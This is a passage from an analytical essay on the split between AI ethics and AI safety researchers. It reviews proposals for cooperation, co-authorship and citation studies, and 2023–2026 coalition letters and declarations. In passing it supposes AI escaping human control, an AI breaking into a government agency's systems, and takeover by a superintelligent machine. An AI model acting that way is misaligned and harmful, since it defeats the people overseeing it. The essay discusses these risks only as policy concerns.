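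According to Häggström, the two sides were still quarrelling after forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI had shortened. If timing were the main thing dividing them, the shorter forecasts should have brought them together. They may have been quarrelling about something else, or many presentists may not believe the forecasts. If they don't, time still matters, but as a disagreement about what AI will be able to do and when.

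### Agreement without shared reasons

Stix and Maas assume that the two sides may never settle their differences. Stix was coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI at the time, and their paper is mainly about how to influence policymakers. They borrow a concept from constitutional law, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a practical measure while disagreeing about the reasons for it. Such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. They suit cases where people urgently need to act on a shared problem, but their underlying disagreement looks intractable or there is too little time to work through it.

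One of their four examples is policy against AI-generated disinformation. A presentist may want to protect an election, while a futurist may think that a society unable to tell what is true will handle advanced AI badly. Another is restrictions on opaque tools for influencing people, which could appeal both to critics of commercial surveillance and to those who fear that one generation might use AI to fix its values permanently. The other two are military AI, where campaigners from both sides had already worked together, and norms for publishing research that others could misuse.

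Stix and Maas support their case with three examples from the history of technology. Nanotechnology researchers let a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 reduce their field to a caricature, and arguably lost a chance to involve politicians in developing the technology responsibly. By contrast, biologists worried about recombinant DNA met at Asilomar in 1975 and agreed on shared standards. Opponents of anti-ballistic missiles kept to a few concrete goals, built relationships with officials and Soviet scientists, and prepared the way for the 1972 treaty.

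The episodes are better evidence that a united front helps than that this particular approach would produce one. Biologists at Asilomar were setting rules for their own laboratories, and the opponents of missile defence shared an understanding of how nuclear deterrence worked. It isn't clear that either group had to overcome a disagreement as deep as the one between people who fear extinction and people who think that fear is a fantasy. Three selected cases also can't show how often unity succeeds.

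Stix and Maas acknowledge several limits to their proposal. An agreement that leaves out each side's reasons may break down without warning when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. It is a stopgap, and by ending the discussion early it may commit both sides to one policy when further argument would have led them both to prefer another. The assumption that AI policy is urgent enough to justify such an agreement is also open to dispute. Finally, a careless agreement may settle on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI", that hides the disagreement and produces no action.

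These limits are the most useful addition to Baum's search for shared tasks. He had already seen that people can support the same action for different reasons, but he gave no test for telling real agreement from apparent agreement. The limits provide one, and his own sample rule, to choose the AI design more beneficial to society, fails it. A rule that a company must notify a government agency within three days of discovering that its AI has broken into the agency's systems would pass. Presentists could support it for accountability, and futurists because governments need early warning when AI gets out of control.

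### Power, money and whose harms count

The proposals so far mostly treat the two sides as colleagues with different priorities. Some critics in AI ethics reject that picture. In a 2023 essay titled "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical", the linguist Emily Bender argued that AI ethics and AI safety were never a single whole that could split. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an early version of *Views on AI aren't binary*, cites her explanation that elites focus on extinction because AI will probably not harm them until it has harmed everybody else.

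Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and denies that the term "artificial intelligence" refers to a coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to exist. She traces how people have used the idea, including to allocate resources. Baum had thought that presentists and futurists could at least unite in promoting AI as a subject of attention, but for Bender even that would concede too much.

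Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) make the most sweeping version of the argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym covers seven movements, from transhumanism to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future matter enormously. Gebru and Torres argue that the ideals behind much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) come from Anglo-American eugenics. They also argue that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the AGI movement, that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders evade accountability. They urge researchers to give up on AGI and instead build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols.

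There are also complaints about money, jobs and influence. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* reports that people who warned about algorithmic harms struggled for funding, and that some lost their jobs, often at companies that now invest heavily in preventing AI from escaping control. It gives no figures for the imbalance and notes that some on the safety side deny there is one. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, described work by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues on how AI safety's supporters had spread through industry, universities and policy organisations, which ensures that they keep a say in the debate.

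Häggström, who says his heart is mostly on the safety side, rejects much of this. He accuses Gebru and Torres of cutting off a quotation from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton just before Hinton said that bias and discrimination needed urgent attention. More importantly, he argues that the merits of the distraction argument depend on whether the existential risk is real. A machine could be dangerous even if the first people to say so held ugly opinions, though the history of an idea can explain who believes it and who funds it.

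Häggström had also expected each side to tell the other to be quiet, but he found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists. This doesn't show that ethicists are less tolerant, because if they have less money and influence, as they say, they have more reason to complain.

### The reply that the binary is false

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* accepts that the grievances exist but denies that they divide people into two camps. People's opinions about extinction, current AI progress and corporate motives come in many combinations, and people on both the political left and right take uncontrollable AI seriously. According to the piece, the main real difference is arguably over how likely AI is to escape human control. AI safety researchers generally think it will eventually be possible to build agents that nobody can control, while AI ethics researchers think the chance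 is negligible for the foreseeable future.

The remedies in the later version include putting different teams within one institution in charge of different risks, testing disputed claims empirically, and having people act as "surprising validators", who say publicly when they agree with the other side. These are sensible ways to reduce hostility, but they would redirect little funding. The 2023 essay does concede that talk of existential risk helps technology companies recruit, attract investment and shape regulation, whether or not the risk is real.

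An even simpler way to dissolve the division would be to define AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, which would include work on biased sentencing tools. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find this definition appealing but in tension with how AI safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. A shared name would also not settle the old arguments about funding.

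### Present harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) offers a more substantial way to connect the two concerns. On the usual "decisive" hypothesis, existential risk comes from an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. On her "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken the systems a society depends on, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. For example, disinformation might erode trust in government while automation puts people out of work and AI-assisted attacks damage infrastructure. Together, these could leave civilisation unable to withstand a crisis it would otherwise have survived.

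If Kasirzadeh is right, futurists have reasons of their own to care about many of the harms that concern AI ethics. How strong those reasons are depends on how much each harm raises the chance of collapse, and she leaves it to others to work out where the critical thresholds lie. Societies have also absorbed many disruptions without collapsing, so her hypothesis needs evidence that these disruptions reinforce each other faster than people can repair the damage.

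The argument also supports the critics less than it seems to, because it makes discrimination an existential issue only to the extent that it helps bring down society as a whole. A sentencing tool that treated a small minority unjustly for decades without destabilising society would still rank low. Bender's complaint was precisely that some people's suffering attracts attention only when it threatens everyone else.

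### Whether Baum's remedy survives

If the conflict is mainly about power, policy is the most useful of Baum's three tasks, because a law can bind a company whatever its motives. Technical research helps with systems built for defined tasks, but Gebru and Torres would not welcome a safer AGI because they don't want anyone to build one. Work on social norms is the least useful, because researchers who care about society still usually can't overrule their employers.

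Baum hoped that societalists would bargain over their differences, which assumes that they accept each other as legitimate partners. Carnegie Council's *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical AI principles* (2023) warns that divisions among natural allies make it easier for vested interests to dismiss criticism. But Torres regards the safety community as part of the problem, and expects its members to join the race to build superintelligence once they think they can control it.

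Häggström thinks the natural opponents of both sides are the accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI quickly with little regulation. He concedes that Torres has some evidence, because the heads of the three leading AI companies endorsed a warning about extinction while racing to develop AI. By Baum's definition, though, accelerationists who promise to benefit humanity are societalists too.

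If the critics are right, a single societalist faction looks unlikely, but people can cooperate on particular laws without one. Someone who shares Torres's suspicions could support the three-day notification rule alongside a safety researcher who wants to halt AI development. They would not have to trust each other, because the rule would bind OpenAI either way.

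## Whether the split narrowed or widened after 2018

The split looks different in public argument, in research and in politics. The public quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety became louder in 2023 than anything Baum had described. Most researchers in each field ignore the other. In American politics, however, people from both fields have begun to sign the same documents.

### The pause letter and its critics

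In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. The letter's signatories included Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. As support, it cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues.

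The four authors replied within days. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic, but thought fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. They wanted regulators to deal with what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and concentrating power. Stix and Maas had hoped people could support the same measure for different reasons. Here both sides supported watermarks, but they cared too much about their reasons to campaign together.

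Roytburg and Miller cite broad support for the pause as a sign that both communities object to unrestrained AI development. They may be right that both object, but the pause letter is a poor example because some of the best-known people in AI ethics publicly rejected it.

That June, Nature ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The journal had published a similar complaint in 2016 as the opinion of two outside authors, Crawford and Calo, but this time its own editors made the distraction argument.

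Some later contributions are harder to assign to either side. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the technology can do. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which both presentists and futurists could support.

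The public record is good evidence that the quarrel got worse in 2023, but weak evidence about what has happened since. One essay doesn't show that the two sides have become less hostile, and Bender was still rejecting the term "artificial intelligence" in 2026. Nobody seems to have counted hostile and friendly statements year by year.

### Who writes papers together

Roytburg and Miller looked for the split in co-authorship. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442. They called a paper pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and mixed if they came from both. They labelled authors the same way, using the keywords from all their papers, and linked any two who had written a paper together.

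The researchers' main result is that 83.1% of the links in their network joined authors in the same group, a measure called homophily, and they call this a schism. But they built the network from the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51% of those authors were mixed. The 83.1% appears to leave the mixed authors out.

The paper's other figures suggest as much. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% connected two safety authors, and of those involving an ethics author, 68.2% connected two ethics authors. If there were 100 links between safety authors, there would be about 36 between the two fields and 77 between ethics authors, so 177 of the 213 links, or 83.1%, would join people in the same field. The percentages are exactly consistent with one another without any links to mixed authors.

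Specialists do prefer to work within their own field. If they had chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about half of these links would have been within a single field. But the result describes how often pure safety authors work with pure ethics authors, and most people in the network are neither.

However, the 51% figure may be too high. A single keyword from the other list is enough to classify an author as mixed, and the safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation". In a trial on 225 papers, the false-positive rate was 41.3% for the safety list and 56% for the ethics list. The language model removed papers that belonged to neither field, but the labels still depended on the keywords, so some mixed authors have probably never worked on the other field's problems.

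Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps, from co-author to co-author, it takes to get from one researcher to another. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics author were connected. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was 21.5%, so the two fields are farther apart than chance would predict. The comparison with pairs inside each field is less dramatic:

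| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, an ethics author was slightly more likely to be connected to a safety author than to another ethics author. Ethics researchers seem to be scattered in small groups, which makes it hard for them to reach anyone, including one another. By seven steps, cross-field pairs no longer differed statistically significantly from the average for pairs within a field.

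Contact between safety and ethics depends on a few people, but mostly because a few very prolific co-authors connect almost everybody in AI. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields, compared with 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. Losing them would damage contact within each field as well as between the two.

### What the papers discuss

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers to see whether researchers take notice of the other side's ideas, which co-authorship doesn't reveal. The 1,775 ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences, both founded in 2018. The 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. These safety papers usefully supplement the conference data, because safety researchers publish much of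 their work as preprints.

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and on how far it integrated the concerns of both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 3 and 4 as high, which gave four categories:

| Category | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
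| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

They checked 272 papers by hand. Their initial agreement with the model was modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, so the final agreement isn't fully independent. The small categories are therefore approximate.

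The 95.4% figure is good evidence of specialisation, but not of hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scoring can't distinguish refusal from having no occasion to discuss them. Someone testing a defence against malicious prompts, for example, may have little reason to discuss biased hiring. The category also includes papers that mention the other field in passing, which account for 21% of all the ethics papers and 34% of all the safety papers.

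When researchers did engage closely with the other field, they bridged the two fields more often than they confronted the other side. Ethics produced 26 of the 32 confronting papers, and safety produced 38 of the 59 bridging papers. This imbalance fits Häggström's impression that calls for silence came mostly from ethicists. One objection from the ethics side was that fears of losing control of AI assume systems that work, when many deployed ones don't.

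The bridging papers concentrated on values. About 31% dealt with moral reasoning, such as how to find out what people value, and about 25% with training systems to follow human preferences. Each topic appeared in roughly 10% of disengaged papers. Safety researchers have methods for giving a system goals, and ethicists ask whose goals it should have, so each group needs the other's work.

None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness, which means keeping a system reliable when its inputs are unfamiliar or somebody is trying to fool it. Twenty percent of disengaged papers did, and at that rate about 12 of the bridging papers would have.

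This looks bad for Baum's hope that technical research would bring the factions together, because robustness to unfamiliar conditions was one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, his main example of shared work. But he only needed researchers to work on problems that mattered to both factions, and they could do that without writing about the factions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh told the model not to count shared topics or methods as engagement, so work on a technique that made both a sentencing tool and a future agent more reliable could easily be classified as disengagement.

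In the same study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found evidence of such overlap when they sorted the papers by risk. Both fields studied opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, malicious use and changes in data after training. When the data change, ethicists ask whether a system stays fair, and safety researchers ask whether it still works. The two fields also shared doubts about testing. Among the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, about three-quarters from each field discussed when evidence supports a claim of safety.

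Other examples count against Baum's assumption that the shared tasks need no compromise. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for reducing toxic speech can make a language model more biased against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that making a system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. An engineer facing such a conflict has to decide which protection matters more, which reopens the argument about priorities.

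Each of these totals combines several years, so none of them shows a trend. The best evidence of a trend is in the supplement to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's paper. They used software to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the two fields year by year. The fields became more similar over time, mainly because safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper. Baum had expected people to move the other way, from near-term concerns to long-term ones.

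The two literatures seem to have come closer together, but the evidence does not establish that the fields have reconciled or that either has learned from the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. Both fields also now study large language models, so their abstracts would share more vocabulary even if the researchers never spoke to each other.

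### Who signs together

In January 2026, the Future of Life Institute brought together a coalition in New Orleans to ratify *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Some of its 33 principles come from AI safety, such as a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Others deal with monopolies, control over personal data, and chatbots that may encourage suicide.

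The institute's announcement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), lists a strange mixture of endorsers, including the teachers' and actors' unions, evangelical leaders, Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader alongside Bengio and Russell. It also lists Meredith Whittaker, who with Kate Crawford co-founded the AI Now Institute, a leading critic of the technology industry. Whittaker signed as president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the messaging service. Three years after the pause letter, the organisation behind it had won the support of at least one prominent figure from the near-term side.

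The list does not include AI Now itself, Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, Data & Society, Access Now or AlgorithmWatch. None appears to have explained its absence, and some may never have been invited. Money and old grievances could have contributed. The Future of Life Institute had just launched an advertising campaign costing up to $8 million, and critics in AI ethics had long complained that the safety side was richer.

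Another possible reason is that none of the 33 principles mentions racism, sexism, bias or discrimination, although several protect family, faith and children. Baum's rewrite of Crawford's op-ed also omitted these subjects. A coalition that includes Bannon may have had to leave discrimination out, but many AI ethics researchers built their careers on it. The signatories agreed only with the "spirit" of the principles, so signing doesn't show that they would support the same law.

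A few months later, the missing ethics groups joined a fight over the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress that would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI for three years. Check My Ads' open letter *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* asks congressional leaders to reject the draft. AI Now, Data & Society and Access Now signed it, along with several large unions and The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

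In the letter, the signatories explained why one provision could threaten such different causes. Supporters of the draft said states could still regulate how companies deploy AI, though not how they develop it. The signatories replied that stopping a model from helping somebody build a biological weapon means changing its training, as does stopping an algorithm from refusing loans on the basis of race. A company could therefore describe almost any rule about an AI's behaviour as a rule about development. Even if the company would lose in court, the cost of the case might deter a state from enforcing its law.

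This is close to what Stix and Maas recommended. The signatories asked for one specific action and didn't have to agree on whether bias or biological weapons mattered more. But drafting a federal law would be harder than opposing a bill, because the same groups would have to decide what companies should test for and which agency should enforce it.

Most of the best-known safety campaigners did not sign this letter, including the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, ControlAI, PauseAI and Encode. All of these except the Center for AI Safety had endorsed the declaration as organisations. Groups often lobby separately, so their absence doesn't mean they supported the bill. They may also have liked more of it than the signatories did. The draft included transparency rules for the largest developers and let a federal centre make rules on audits, both of which the signatories themselves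 called legitimate.

At least a dozen organisations signed both documents, including Public Citizen, Common Cause, Parents RISE! and the American Federation of Teachers. Most of them work on consumer protection, labour, democracy or children rather than on AI alone. Baum wanted AI experts to reconcile so that they could influence policy together, but in 2026 these outside groups, which had their own reasons to care about AI, were doing more than the researchers to connect the two sides in American politics.

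### Ng and Crawford, ten years on

Baum cited Andrew Ng and Kate Crawford as examples of the same faction, and both cared about AI's effects on society. If he was right about the underlying divide, they should have been able to join the same societalist camp.

Ng later opposed much of the regulation that Crawford's allies wanted. In July 2025, he wrote in the newsletter of his education company, DeepLearning.AI, that he was disappointed Congress had dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove it. He argued that when a technology is new and poorly understood, lobbyists find it easiest to win rules that hurt competition and open-source software.

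Crawford's work focused increasingly on power. Her book *Atlas of AI* (2021) describes AI as an industry that depends on mining, low-paid labour and mass data collection. AI Now's signature on the preemption letter isn't a personal statement by her, but it is consistent with her view that the public needs ways to restrain the companies.

Ng was arguing about what would be good for society, so by Baum's definition he is a societalist, and so is Crawford. But he disagrees on state regulation with the institute she co-founded. That institute has found an ally in a group that worries about advanced AI, which Ng once compared to overpopulation on Mars. Ng differs from both organizations on whether governments should restrain AI companies now, and how much they can do so without protecting the largest ones from competition.
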